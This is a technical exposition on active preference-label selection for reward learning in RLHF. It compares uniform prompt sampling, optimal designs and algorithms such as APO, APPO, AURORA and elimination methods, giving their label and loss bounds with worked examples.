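1. After T draws, the expected sum of the zzᵀ terms is T·V̄. By the matrix Chernoff bound, a standard result on sums of random matrices, the actual sum is at least half of that in every direction with probability 1 − δ, provided that T is at least 7ℓ_max log(d/δ).
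2. The squared width of z_x under V is then at most 2ℓ_x/T.
3. Every label has a weight of at least 1/κ, so the squared width under H is at most 2κℓ_x/T.
4. If the estimate ranks the two responses correctly, the policy loses nothing on x. If it ranks them wrongly, the loss is no larger than the error in the estimated reward difference, which is at most β times the width.

The loss on x is therefore at most β√(2κℓ_x/T), and the worst-prompt gap is at most

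β√(2κℓ_max/T).

An optimal design gives the same formula with d in place of ℓ_max and without the factor of 2, which allows for unlucky draws and approaches 1 as T grows. Uniform sampling therefore needs about ℓ_max/d times as many labels to get the same guarantee.

For prompts A, B and C, used earlier to illustrate APO, the leverages under uniform sampling are 2.38, 2.03 and 1.60. Dividing the largest by d = 2 gives 1.19, which matches the 16% saving calculated earlier for the optimal design. In the problem with one rare prompt among N, the leverages are N/(N − 1) for the common prompts and N for the rare one. The 120° angle between the two directions doesn't affect these values, because applying the same invertible linear map to every feature vector leaves leverage unchanged. Uniform sampling therefore needs N/2 times as many labels as the optimal design, or 5,000 times as many for a pool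 of 10,000.

Each prompt gets 1/N of the labels, so no leverage can exceed N. The ratio ℓ_max/d therefore lies between 1 and N/d. With 768 features and 10,000 prompts, it is at most about 13. A ratio as large as the one in the rare-prompt problem requires a large pool and very few features.

Step 1 also requires many labels. For the rare prompt in a pool of 10,000, the condition with δ = 0.05 holds at about 258,000 labels, about 26 of them for that prompt. Taking the prompts in turn instead of drawing them at random would avoid unlucky draws, but each pair's share of the labels, and therefore its leverage, would stay the same.

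### The average prompt

The average gap gives each prompt in the pool the weight 1/N, which is also its share of the labels under uniform sampling. The trace identity used earlier for optimal designs therefore gives the average leverage exactly:

(1/N) Σ_x ℓ_x = trace(V̄⁻¹V̄) = d.

The average of √ℓ_x is at most the square root of the average leverage, so the average gap is at most β√(2κd/T). Apart from the factor of √2, this is the bound an optimal design gives for the worst prompt. The rare prompt may have leverage N, but it is only one prompt in the pool. In general, at most 1% of a pool can have leverage above 100d, so for at least 99% of prompts the bound on the loss is at most ten times its value at leverage d.

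An allocation that protects the worst prompt can even make the average worse. This happens in the earlier pool of 100 prompts, where 99 share one direction and the last has its own. The table gives the widths after 10,000 labels under the unweighted matrix V, with a negligible regularizer.

| Share of labels for the last prompt | Largest width | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform sampling) | 0.100 | 0.0110 |
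| 4.5% | 0.047 | 0.0106 |
| 9.1% | 0.033 | 0.0107 |
| 50% (optimal design) | 0.014 | 0.0141 |

The optimal design reduces the largest width by a factor of seven but raises the average width by 29%. It would need two-thirds more labels than uniform sampling to reach the same average width. A small shift of labels towards the rare prompt improves both measures. Giving that prompt 4.5% of the labels halves the largest width and minimizes the average width, though this saves only about 6% of the labels compared with uniform sampling.

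### Several responses to each prompt

When a prompt has more than two responses, the algorithm must also choose which pair to show the labeler. It can draw the prompt uniformly and then select that prompt's widest pair. *Design of Experiments for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Zanette, Dong and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this kind of rule for numerical rewards. Contexts come from the distribution on which the policy will later be tested, and for each one the algorithm tries the action with the greatest width. About d²/ε² observations are enough for an average gap of ε, up to logarithmic factors.

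The same idea works for preference labels when combined with the confidence bound of Das and colleagues. Neither paper combines the two, but the proof is short. Let W_t(x) be the width of the widest pair for prompt x in round t, under the matrix H_t. The policy follows the average of all the estimates, as in APO.

1. Das and colleagues' argument bounds the loss on any prompt x by β_T times the average of W_t(x) over the T rounds. This part of their proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose its prompts.
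2. Averaging over the pool bounds the average gap by β_T times the average of W_t(x) over both rounds and prompts.
3. The prompt x_t is a fresh uniform draw, independent of everything that determined H_t. The expected width of the pair queried in round t is therefore exactly the average of W_t(x) over the pool.
4. The elliptic potential bound limits the sum of the queried widths, as it does for APO.

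The expected average gap is at most

β_T·√(2κd log(1 + T/(λκd))/T) + 2Sδ,

with the same adjustment to the constant that APO's bound needs. The last term covers the runs in which the confidence bound fails, since no policy can lose more than 2S. Without that term, this is APO's bound on the worst-prompt gap. Uniform sampling thus guarantees on average what APO guarantees for every prompt.

The two proofs differ only in step 3. APO's selection rule limits the width for every prompt, whereas a uniform draw matches the pool only on average. The width for a rare prompt can stay far above that average for a long time. Zanette and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the error on the worst context may be hard to reduce if some directions are rarely available.

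Their proof also covers individual runs, not just the expectation. It uses a reversed form of Bernstein's inequality to show that, with high probability, the sum of the expected widths is at most a constant times the sum of the observed widths, plus a logarithmic term. Unlike the Chernoff argument, this derivation doesn't need a minimum budget of order ℓ_max.

Choosing the responses well still matters. Zanette and colleagues show that selecting actions at random can require exponentially many observations in d. If each prompt has K responses, a random pair is the widest with probability 2/(K(K − 1)), which is one in six when K = 4. Random pairs would need up to about six times as many labels for the same guarantee. In the hard problem of Scheid and colleagues, which has 65,536 responses, the factor could be about two billion.

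Zanette and colleagues compared their method with random choice of documents on data from a Yahoo search-ranking challenge. Both methods received the same queries and could choose among up to 20 documents for each. Although the reward wasn't exactly linear in the 300 features, their method matched or beat random choice, with the largest lead when there were few observations. Because the queries were identical, the whole improvement came from choosing actions, which here were the documents.

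The published algorithm is more complicated than the width rule because it has to fix its data-collection policy before new contexts arrive. It runs the width rule on a set of past contexts, stores the resulting policies, and then applies one of them at random to each new context. A developer who already has the prompt pool doesn't need these steps and can instead draw T prompts, go through them in order, choose each pair by its width under V, and send all T comparisons to the labelers at once.

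### How much choosing prompts can improve the average

The average-gap bound for uniform sampling has the usual rate, but a better choice of prompts could still reduce it on particular problems. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, study this for numerical rewards and a known distribution of contexts. They average the largest squared width over actions in each context across that distribution. They prove that when contexts are drawn from the distribution, the expected average is at least d/T as the regularizer tends to zero, however the algorithm chooses its actions. An algorithm can therefore get below d/T only by choosing contexts.

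Their algorithm calculates the sampling distribution over context-action pairs that minimizes this average, draws T pairs from it independently, and fits the reward once. The resulting average gap is of order √(βC/T), where their β corresponds to the squared confidence radius in the formulas above and C is the smallest average leverage that any distribution can achieve. C is at most d, because an optimal design keeps every leverage at or below d, but on some problems it stays below 4 however large d becomes. On those problems, the bound on the gap shrinks by a factor of order √d, and the number of labels needed to reach a given bound shrinks by a factor of order d.

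Such a problem has d contexts. One is very common, and each of the other d − 1 has probability 1/d² and its own feature. With d = 50, the common context has probability 98.04% and each rare one 0.04%. Sampling in proportion to these probabilities gives an average leverage of 50. If half the observations go to the common context and the other half are split evenly among the rare ones, the leverages are 2 and 98, and their average is

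0.9804 × 2 + 0.0196 × 98 = 3.9.

That is a thirteenfold reduction in the number of observations for the same average squared width. But the choice of action affects the reward only in the rare contexts, where the best action earns 1 and the others earn 0. A policy that chose wrongly in every rare context would have an average gap of only 0.0196, so the reduction matters only to someone who needs an average gap well below 0.02.

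Brunskill and colleagues also confirm that choosing contexts doesn't improve the worst-case rate. Some problems have no unusually informative contexts, and for those problems, C is of order d.

Their experiments suggest that many practical problems do have some. In one, a policy had to choose a low, medium or high dose of the blood thinner warfarin for each of 5,650 patients. Algorithms that drew patients at random often needed about 5,000 more observations to match the algorithm that chose them. In another, the policy had to recommend one of five jokes to each of 2,000 users, and the algorithms that drew users at random sometimes needed 1,500 more observations. One baseline used the same kind of optimization but drew its contexts at random, so comparing against it isolates the benefit of choosing contexts.

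These results are stronger evidence than any of the bounds for choosing prompts to help the average. They don't carry over directly to APO or ODPO, because Brunskill and colleagues minimized an average width, while APO and ODPO reduce the largest width. In the pool of 100 prompts, those two aims lead to very different allocations.

### Coverage and pessimism

Some guarantees apply to labels that the learner had no part in choosing. Their condition is coverage, meaning that the comparisons must include enough information about the responses that a good policy would give. Zhu and colleagues obtain one by replacing the greedy policy with a pessimistic one. For each policy, the learner finds the weights in the confidence ellipsoid that make it look worst, and it then selects the policy whose worst case is best. For n labels and a single prompt and response, their bound on the average gap is

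C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (E_x[φ(x,π*(x))] − v)‖.

In this formula, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the data, B is an upper bound on the norm of the weights, γ is a lower bound on the slope of σ (so 1/γ corresponds to κ), and π* is the best policy. The vector v is a fixed reference point, which the method needs because the labels depend only on differences in reward.

The last factor measures coverage. It averages the features over prompts before taking the norm, so a direction that appears in one prompt out of N has a weight of only 1/N. The data need to cover only a single vector, the average features of the best policy relative to v, and not the responses that the best policy would never give.

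Uniform prompt sampling satisfies this condition easily when prompts have few responses. Let v be the average features of some baseline policy. The vector to be covered is then the average of z, where z is now the difference in features between the best response and the baseline response to the same prompt. If every label compared these two responses, the coverage factor would be at most 1, because E[z]ᵀ(E[zzᵀ])⁻¹E[z] can't exceed 1 for any random vector z. With four responses and random pairs, one label in six is for this pair, so the factor is at most √6 once the data are close to their expected average. For fixed κ, the average gap then falls as √(d/n) instead of d/√n.

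This rate is better in d than the one for greedy policies above, and the learner doesn't have to choose prompts or responses. It doesn't contradict the lower bound of order d/√T that Scheid and colleagues proved, because the coverage factor for their 65,536 responses could be as large as about 46,000. Achieving the better rate takes more computation, because the learner has to search over policies and weights together.

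Zhu and colleagues note that the ordinary greedy policy performs well without pessimism when the data cover every direction well. In their example where the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 for any number of labels, only one label covers a relevant direction, and that label can be wrong. Uniform sampling from a fixed pool gives every prompt more and more labels as the budget grows, so it avoids this failure unless the choice of responses reintroduces it.

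### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice, developers rarely ask a language model to pick the response with the highest estimated reward outright. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before preference training. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a larger η means a weaker penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that under this objective a simple algorithm with randomly drawn prompts has a much faster rate.

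In each round, the algorithm draws a prompt from the distribution on which the policy will be judged. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from π₀, then refits the reward to all the labels by maximum likelihood. The new policy would be optimal if the estimated reward were correct. The algorithm computes no widths and uses neither optimism nor pessimism.

Under the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1, the total shortfall in J over T rounds is of order

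e^η · D · log(M·T/δ).

M is the number of candidate reward functions, which the theorem assumes is finite. D is the eluder dimension, a measure of how long new comparisons can remain uncertain. For a linear reward, D is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, for the same reason as in the elliptic potential bound. Because the total shortfall grows logarithmically with T, the number of labels needed for an average shortfall of ε is of order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average shortfall therefore takes about twice as many labels, compared with four times as many under the unpenalized bounds.

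The penalty makes this possible by smoothing the policy. The best policy under J has the form

π(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x)·exp(η·r(x,a)),

so a small error in the reward changes the response probabilities slightly instead of switching the policy from one response to another. Suppose two responses have equal probability under π₀, η = 1, and one reward is higher by 0.1, but the estimate puts it lower by 0.1. A policy that simply picks the higher estimate loses 0.1 in reward. The penalized policy chooses the better response with probability 0.475 instead of 0.525, and its shortfall in J is only 0.005. If the true difference and the estimated one are both half as large, the first loss falls by half and the second by three-quarters. Wu and colleagues prove the general version: the shortfall is at most η times an average squared error in the reward.

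The penalty also ensures that responses drawn from π₀ cover those of the best policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each response between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under π₀. Sampling from π₀ therefore produces each response with at least e^(−η) times its probability under the best policy.

This second property is also where the exponential constant comes from. For labels collected in advance, Wu and colleagues' theorem requires at least

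6η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(M/δ)/ε

labels. C is a coverage coefficient, and it is about 1 if both responses come from π₀. The factor 6η·e^(2η+1) is 121 for η = 1, 1.8 million for η = 5 and 79 billion for η = 10. The theorem is therefore useful only when the penalty is fairly strong. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. In simulations with η = 1 and six responses, their algorithm performed about as well as optimistic ones, with a slightly higher total shortfall.

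A rare prompt is still a problem, because the limit on probability ratios guarantees that the data cover the responses to each prompt, but not that they cover the prompts. In the milder version of Das and colleagues' example, every reward difference is 0.5, but the estimate from the common prompts' labels is about −0.25 for the rare prompt. With η = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the penalty reduces the shortfall on the rare prompt from 0.5 to about 0.07, where it stays until that prompt gets a label.

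### When users send different prompts

All the guarantees for the average gap under uniform sampling assume that the pool contains prompts in the same proportions as users send them. Developers often change the pool's proportions on purpose. The InstructGPT team, for example, removed near-duplicate prompts and limited the number from each user. Both steps make common requests a smaller share of the pool than of the prompts users send.

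In the pool of 100 prompts, suppose that 30% of users send the last prompt, although it makes up 1% of the pool. The average leverage over users is then

0.7 × 1.01 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7,

instead of 2, so the same bound on the average gap takes about 15 times as many labels. In general, if no prompt is more than R times as common in use as in the pool, the average leverage is at most R·d.

A developer who knows what users will send can fix this without measuring any uncertainty. Giving the last prompt 30% of the labels brings the average leverage over users back to exactly 2. For many pools, weighting prompts by how often users send them may be the easiest improvement on uniform sampling.

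The same calculation applies when some mistakes do more harm than others. If a wrong answer to the last prompt does 100 times as much harm as a wrong answer to any other, perhaps because the prompt concerns a drug overdose, that prompt counts as if it were 100 times as common. Its weight rises to about 50%, and the weighted average leverage under uniform sampling rises to about 51. Sampling by these weights would give the prompt about half the labels and reduce the average to 2 again. An optimal design based on the features alone would give nearly the same allocation.

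An optimal design has a clear advantage when the developer can't predict what users will send or which mistakes will be serious. It keeps every leverage at or below d, so the average leverage is at most d for any mixture of prompts from the pool. Uniform sampling guarantees an average of d only for the pool's own mixture, and its average is ℓ_max for the least favorable mixture.

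## Comparing only responses that could still be the best

APO can use labels on pairs of responses already known to be poor. AE-Borda instead uses its confidence intervals to rule out responses that could not be the best, then looks for the pair with the widest interval among those left.

### Candidate responses

Take two responses a and b to the same prompt, with feature difference z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,b). The upper confidence bound on a's advantage over b is

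U_t(a,b) = z·θ̂_t + β_t·w_t(z).

A response a is a candidate if U_t(a,b) ≥ 0 for every rival b, meaning that no rival is certainly better than a.

When the intervals contain the true reward differences, the pair of candidate responses with the widest interval limits how much reward the policy can lose on the prompt. The proof has three steps.

1. The best response a* is a candidate. Its true advantage over every rival is at least zero, and the upper bound is at least as large as the true advantage.
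2. The greedy choice â, which has the highest estimated reward, is also a candidate. Its estimated advantage over every rival is at least zero, and the term β_t·w_t(z) can only increase it.
3. Let z now be the feature difference between a* and â. The policy that picks â loses z·θ*, which is at most z·θ̂_t + β_t·w_t(z). The first term is at most zero because â has the highest estimate. The loss is therefore at most β_t times the width of this pair, and no wider than the widest pair of candidates allows.

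For each prompt, the algorithm finds the responses that could still be the best and, among them, the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. It then selects the prompt where this uncertainty is largest and asks the labeler to compare that pair. A prompt with only one possible best response left needs no more labels. If every prompt has only one, the algorithm can stop because the greedy policy is already optimal.

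### What the 1/√T proof needs

APO's error bound doesn't automatically carry over. Its proof compares the best response to a prompt with the response the final policy picks, and requires that pair to have been available in every round. Recomputing the candidate sets each round can break this condition. The estimated rewards change as labels come in, so a response excluded in round 50 may return in round 60 and end up as the policy's choice. In round 50, the algorithm couldn't compare that response with the best one, even though their reward difference may have been more uncertain than that of the pair it queried.

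Two changes repair the proof. First, each set starts with all the responses to its prompt, and in each round the algorithm permanently removes any response that is certainly worse than another member. Second, the final policy chooses the response in the last set with the highest reward under the averaged weights θ̄. If the intervals hold in every round, a* never leaves its set. The policy's choice then has at least as high a reward under θ̄ as a*, and both responses were in the set in every round. The remaining steps of Das and colleagues' proof apply unchanged and give the same bound, of order d√(κ/T).

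A simpler repair is to keep the greedy policy from the round where β_t times the width of the queried pair was smallest. In each round, this product limits the greedy policy's loss on every prompt in the pool. Its smallest value can't exceed its average, which the elliptic potential bound already controls, so the sets don't have to shrink and the estimates don't have to be averaged.

Removing poor responses doesn't improve the worst-case rate, but it can help the algorithm detect when to stop. Let the minimum reward gap Δ be the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response to it, over all prompts. While a suboptimal response remains a candidate, its pair with the best response has width at least Δ/(2β). The squared widths of the queried pairs add up to at most order κd, apart from logarithms, so a suboptimal response can remain for only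 about κd²/Δ² rounds for fixed S. After that, every candidate set has one member if no prompt has tied best responses. APO reaches an optimal policy after a number of labels of the same order, but its rule can't detect this without knowing Δ.

### A prompt with four responses

Suppose the responses have three features and the following estimated rewards under θ̂ = (1, 0.2, 0.1).

| Response | Features | Estimated reward |
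|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.86 |
| B | (0.8, −0.3, 0) | 0.74 |
| C | (−0.6, 0, 0.5) | −0.55 |
| D | (−0.6, 0, −0.5) | −0.65 |

The information matrix H is diagonal with entries 100, 25 and 4, so past labels cover the first feature well and the third poorly. With β = 2, the six pairs have these intervals:

| Pair | Estimated difference | Width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 to 0.36 |
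| A − C | 1.41 | 0.29 | 0.82 to 2.00 |
| A − D | 1.51 | 0.29 | 0.92 to 2.10 |
| B − C | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.70 to 1.88 |
| B − D | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.80 to 1.98 |
| C − D | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.90 to 1.10 |

APO would compare C with D because they are the widest pair. But both are certainly worse than A, and labeling them gives no information about the second feature, the only one that separates A from B. If this were the only prompt, APO would select C and D roughly 110 times before moving to another pair. The candidate rule compares A with B straight away.

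The choice of prompt changes too. If the widest pair on a second prompt were two candidates with a width of 0.3, APO would still select the first prompt, because C and D form a wider pair there. The candidate rule would select the second prompt, because the widest candidate pair on the first has a width of only 0.12.

### When comparing poor responses is useful

Excluding C and D from the comparisons can also be a mistake. Suppose their features are instead (−0.6, 0.6, 0) and (−0.6, −0.6, 0), and everything else stays the same. Both are still certainly worse than A, and they are still the widest pair, but they now differ only in the feature that separates A from B. They differ in it twice as much as A and B do, so one label comparing C with D gives about four times as much information about A and B as one comparing A with B. If the estimates stay the same, settling whether A or B is better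 takes about 840 labels comparing A with B, or about 210 comparing C with D.

The candidate rule therefore identifies the reward difference that matters but may not pick the best comparison for measuring it. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) separate these two choices in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and uses it to generate plausibly optimal policies. It finds two of these policies whose difference in total reward is very uncertain, then selects the query that should give the most information about that difference. The query may ask for a comparison or a numerical rating, and it doesn't have to involve what either policy would do.

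Lindner and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated environments, where it learned similar or better policies from fewer queries than methods that try to reduce the error in the reward everywhere. Those tasks had no pool of prompts. The same idea would be easy to apply to one under a linear reward, though. Let u be the widest candidate pair. One label on any comparison z, with weight ω = σ′(z·θ̂), reduces the squared width of u by

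ω(uᵀH⁻¹z)² / (1 + ω·zᵀH⁻¹z).

The algorithm could query whichever comparison in the pool makes this largest, even one from another prompt. The proof of the 1/√T bound doesn't cover this version, because it requires the queried comparison to be at least as wide as u.

### Promising items when prompts arrive unchosen

The candidate rule for a single prompt comes from work on recommender systems. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that receives K random items in each round and shows two of them to a user, who picks one. Their first algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair, keeps the items whose upper bound against every rival is above zero and shows the widest pair among them. (The strict inequality is a small flaw, since two items with identical features would exclude each other.)

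They left out poor items to limit losses during learning, not to reduce the number of labels. The learner's loss in each round is the average shortfall of the two items it shows, so showing two bad ones leads to a large loss.

If a response a is still a candidate, its estimated reward is at most β·w below that of the best response a*, where w is the width of the pair (a, a*). Its true reward is then at most 2β·w below. Both responses shown in a round are candidates, and their pair is at least as wide as the pair that either forms with a*. The loss of each is therefore at most 2β times the width of the pair shown, and the elliptic potential bound limits how much these widths can add up to. The total loss over T rounds is of order d√T, up to logarithms, with a constant proportional to κ.

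Dividing by T gives an average loss of order d/√T. The items in each round come from the same distribution, so this bound applies to the average prompt, and the loss on a rare prompt can still be large. Drawing prompts uniformly and asking about the widest pair among all responses gives the same rate in d and T.

Saha and Gopalan's second algorithm improves the rate to √(d/T), up to logarithmic factors that include log K. Each round has several stages, and each stage requires intervals half as wide as the last. If a pair is too uncertain for the current stage, the algorithm shows that pair and records the answer for that stage. Otherwise it removes items whose estimates are clearly too low and moves to the next stage. Keeping each stage's answers separate makes them statistically independent once the pairs are fixed, which removes a factor of √d from the intervals. The sets shrink only within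 a round, because the next round brings new items. With a fixed pool, the same prompt comes up again, so responses already ruled out for it can stay ruled out.

The improved rate comes with a very long initial phase of random comparisons. For ten features and true weights of norm 1, the theorem's formula requires more than 160 billion of them, even before its unspecified constants are included. The first algorithm's radius is also too large to be useful. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 181. Even if two responses had the largest possible reward difference, the learner would need about 33,000 labels comparing the two before it could remove the worse one. A developer who wants to remove responses with a realistic number of labels has to choose a smaller radius by hand and give up the guarantee. APO's selection rule avoids this problem because it uses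 only the widths.

Saha's extended version, *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021), adds a lower bound for the case where people pick the best of q items instead of the better of two. For any q, the worst-case total loss is still at least of order √(dT).

In simulations with 10 features and 50 items per round, both algorithms had a lower total loss than three earlier methods, two of which didn't use the items' features. Saha reports that the first algorithm often did better in practice than the second, which has the better bound. None of the earlier methods picks the pair with the widest uncertainty from all the items, so the simulations don't isolate the benefit of removing poor items.

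### Skipping labels below a threshold

Saha's learner gets a label in every round, whether or not it needs one. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the algorithm skip it. Their algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), also accepts prompts as they arrive at random. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws one response b uniformly at random.
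2. It picks the response a with the highest upper bound U_t(a,b) on its advantage over b.
3. If the width of this pair is at most a threshold Γ, it uses a and asks for no label.
4. Otherwise it draws a replacement for a from its current policy, asks the labeler to compare the replacement with b, and updates the estimate and the policy.

Skipping a prompt is safe if the threshold Γ is small enough. Because a has the highest upper bound, its reward is at most 2β·w below that of the best response, where w is the width of its pair with b. Ji and colleagues set Γ so that 2βΓ is less than the minimum reward gap Δ, which keeps the loss on a skipped prompt below Δ. By the definition of Δ, any nonzero loss is at least Δ, so the loss must be zero.

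The threshold that achieves this is of order Δ/√d. The squared widths of the labelled pairs have a limited sum, and each is more than Γ², so the number of labels is at most of order d/Γ². Up to logarithms, this gives

- d²/Δ² labels,
- a total loss of d²/Δ.

Neither bound grows with the number of prompts that arrive. Both leave out κ, which enters squared.

The published proof has a gap. It assumes that every labelled pair is wider than Γ, but step 3 tests one pair and step 4 may send a different one to the labeler. Step 4 could pair b with itself, which would make the label worthless. Sending the tested pair instead fixes the count of labels. It also makes the policy update unnecessary for bounding the loss, because the argument from the highest upper bound then covers the labelled rounds too.

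### When the minimum gap is close to zero

The label bound is useful only if Δ is fairly large. If d = 10 and we ignore constants, d²/Δ² is 400 for Δ = 0.5, 10,000 for Δ = 0.1 and a million for Δ = 0.01. Once Δ falls below d/√T, the bound exceeds the number of prompts T, and APPO may need a label for every prompt. APPO's guarantee for the total loss is then no better than the usual d√T, which Ji and colleagues also give for a threshold of zero.

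In a large pool, Δ is likely to be tiny. Suppose each of 10,000 prompts has four responses with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The median Δ is then about 0.000017, which makes d²/Δ² about 330 billion. One nearly tied prompt determines the threshold for the whole pool, even though choosing the wrong one of its nearly tied responses would barely lower the reward.

A developer can avoid this by accepting a small loss ε instead of requiring the best response. With Γ = ε/(2β), the loss on every skipped prompt is at most ε, and the tested-pair version needs at most about κ²d²/ε² labels, however small Δ is. The developer also doesn't need to know Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest finding a value by grid search, but each trial may need its own labels.

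*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier algorithm, AURORA, that also doesn't need to know Δ. AURORA keeps every reward function still consistent with the labels, and asks for a label only when more than one response is best under at least one of those functions. The number of labels is at most of order min(T, D²/Δ²), where D is the eluder dimension, and the total loss is at most of order min(√T, D/Δ). These bounds omit factors that depend on A, the number of responses. Ji and colleagues put those factors at A³ for the labels and A² for the loss, or 64 and 16 with four responses.

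AURORA's candidate set can also be smaller than the one defined by pairwise bounds. Suppose three responses have values −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, and the sign of its weight is unknown. The middle response could beat either of the others, so it passes every pairwise test. But it can't beat both at once, so AURORA would drop it unless a weight of exactly zero produced a tie. Under a linear reward, the smaller set still contains both the best response and the greedy choice when the intervals hold, so the proof for the pool also applies to it. Checking whether a response belongs to the smaller set takes more computation, because the algorithm has to search for a single weight vector that makes that response best.

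### Skipping as a way of choosing prompts

An algorithm that skips labels can't choose which prompts arrive, but it can choose which ones to label. In the earlier pool of 100 prompts, 99 share one direction and the last has its own. Suppose prompts arrive uniformly at random, and the algorithm asks for a label whenever the width of the prompt's only pair exceeds 0.1, under the unweighted matrix with λ = 1. It collects 99 labels in total from the prompts that share a direction, then skips them. It also collects 99 labels from the last prompt, which takes about 9,900 arrivals. Labelling every arrival until both widths reached 0.1 would take about 9,900 labels instead of 198.

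The 198 labels are split equally between the two directions, as in the optimal design. A developer who has the whole pool doesn't need to wait for the last prompt to arrive, since checking a width takes only computation. They could go through the pool repeatedly and label every pair whose width is above 0.1. This would give the same split, and once no such pair remained, the bound on the loss would hold for every prompt.

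## Asking about pairs whose order is still undecided

A developer who labels every pair until its confidence interval is narrower than a threshold will sometimes keep collecting labels long after it is clear which response is better. Suppose the interval for a reward difference runs from 0.5 to 3.5. The interval is wide, but all of it is above zero, so the first response is better wherever in the interval the true difference lies. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, raise this objection to APO's width rule and to standard optimal design, which both depend on the lengths of intervals but not on their location. They would instead label pairs whose intervals still contain zero.

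### Ranking every pair correctly

Each pair in this setting consists of two given responses to the same prompt, so a prompt with more than two responses contributes several pairs. The learner ranks a pair correctly if z·θ̂ has the same sign as z·θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must rank every pair in the pool correctly. It has no fixed label budget but should use as few labels as possible.

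Zhao and Jun give two reasons for preferring this goal to a small worst-prompt gap. First, earlier bounds on the gap are the same for easy and hard pools. This is a criticism of the proofs more than of the measure, and the label bounds of Ji and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues do improve when the minimum reward gap is large. Second, the gap does not depend on the order of responses below the best. If three responses have rewards 1, 0.01 and 0, a policy that picks the first has a gap of zero, even if the reward model ranks the other two in the wrong order.

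The second reason has some merit, because reinforcement learning uses the estimated rewards of many responses, including mediocre ones. But it also uses the sizes of the reward differences, which a correct ranking does not determine. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves every ranking the same but turns an estimated difference of 0.5 into 5. With η = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the penalized policy described earlier would then choose the better response 99% of the time instead of 62%.

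### Dividing width by the reward difference

Suppose someone knew θ* and only had to decide how to divide the labels. For a design π, let

H(π) = Σ π(z) σ′(z·θ*) zzᵀ.

After T labels, the half-width of the interval for z is about √(zᵀH(π)⁻¹z/T), times a constant and a logarithmic factor. The estimate ranks the pair correctly once this half-width is below |z·θ*|. The number of labels the pair needs is therefore proportional to its squared width divided by its squared reward difference. The best design makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible:

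ρ* = min over π of max over z of zᵀH(π)⁻¹z / (z·θ*)².

Unlike standard optimal design, this method divides by the squared reward difference, so a pair with a difference of 0.1 counts a hundred times as much as a pair with the same width and a difference of 1.

The ratio comes from work on numerical measurements. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) uses it to find all points where an unknown function exceeds a threshold, such as the parts of a channel deep enough for ships. Ranking pairs is the same task with a threshold of zero. *Optimal Thresholding Linear Bandit* (2024) also derives a lower bound from a similar ratio. Zhao and Jun add the weights σ′ that yes-or-no labels require.

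Their intervals are also shorter than APO's when there are many features. They use a confidence bound that Jun and colleagues proved in 2021, in which the half-width of z is at most

2.4·√(log(2(2 + m)/δ))·√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where m is the number of distinct pairs labelled. APO's radius grows as √d, but d doesn't appear in this multiplier. There are two conditions. No label may influence which pairs the algorithm selects, and every labelled pair must already have a squared width of at most 1/γ, where

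γ = 64·(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)).

### The elimination algorithm

Nobody knows θ* in advance, so the algorithm approximates the ideal design in rounds, with a precision ε that starts at 1 and halves each time.

1. In a warm-up, collect labels under a standard optimal design and make a first estimate of θ*. Mark every pair as undecided.
2. Using the latest estimate to compute the weights, choose the design that makes the largest width among the undecided pairs as small as possible. Collect enough labels to bring the half-width of every undecided pair down to ε.
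3. Fit a new estimate to this round's labels alone, and remove every pair whose estimated difference is larger than ε in absolute value.
4. Halve ε and return to step 2 until no undecided pairs remain.
5. Collect a second, fresh set of labels on all the comparisons from the main rounds, and fit the final reward to those.

Step 3 is safe because the estimated difference is within ε of the true one, so an estimate larger than ε in magnitude has the right sign. The round also removes every pair whose true difference exceeds 2ε. If the smallest difference in the pool is 0.1, the algorithm needs at most six rounds.

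The design in step 2 covers the undecided pairs, but it can send labelers any pair, including one whose order is already clear. A label on such a pair can be more informative about an undecided pair than a label on the undecided pair itself, as with the two poor responses in the earlier example.

The warm-up makes the estimated weights accurate to within a factor of three. Let κ* be the largest value of 1/σ′(z·θ*) in the pool. The warm-up takes at least

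3κ*·d·γ·log(2N(2 + N)/δ)

labels, so the developer needs an upper limit on κ*, which depends on the unknown rewards. For 100 pairs with 15 features, reward differences up to 1 and δ = 0.05, this formula gives more than six million labels. APO needs no such phase.

The confidence bound requires the second collection in step 5. The bound holds within one round because the algorithm fixes all comparisons before seeing that round's labels. It doesn't apply to an estimate fitted to data pooled across rounds, since earlier labels influenced later comparisons. Zhao and Jun say that many other confidence bounds have the same restriction, but the one Das and colleagues prove for APO holds even when labels guide the choice of pairs, though its interval includes the extra factor √d.

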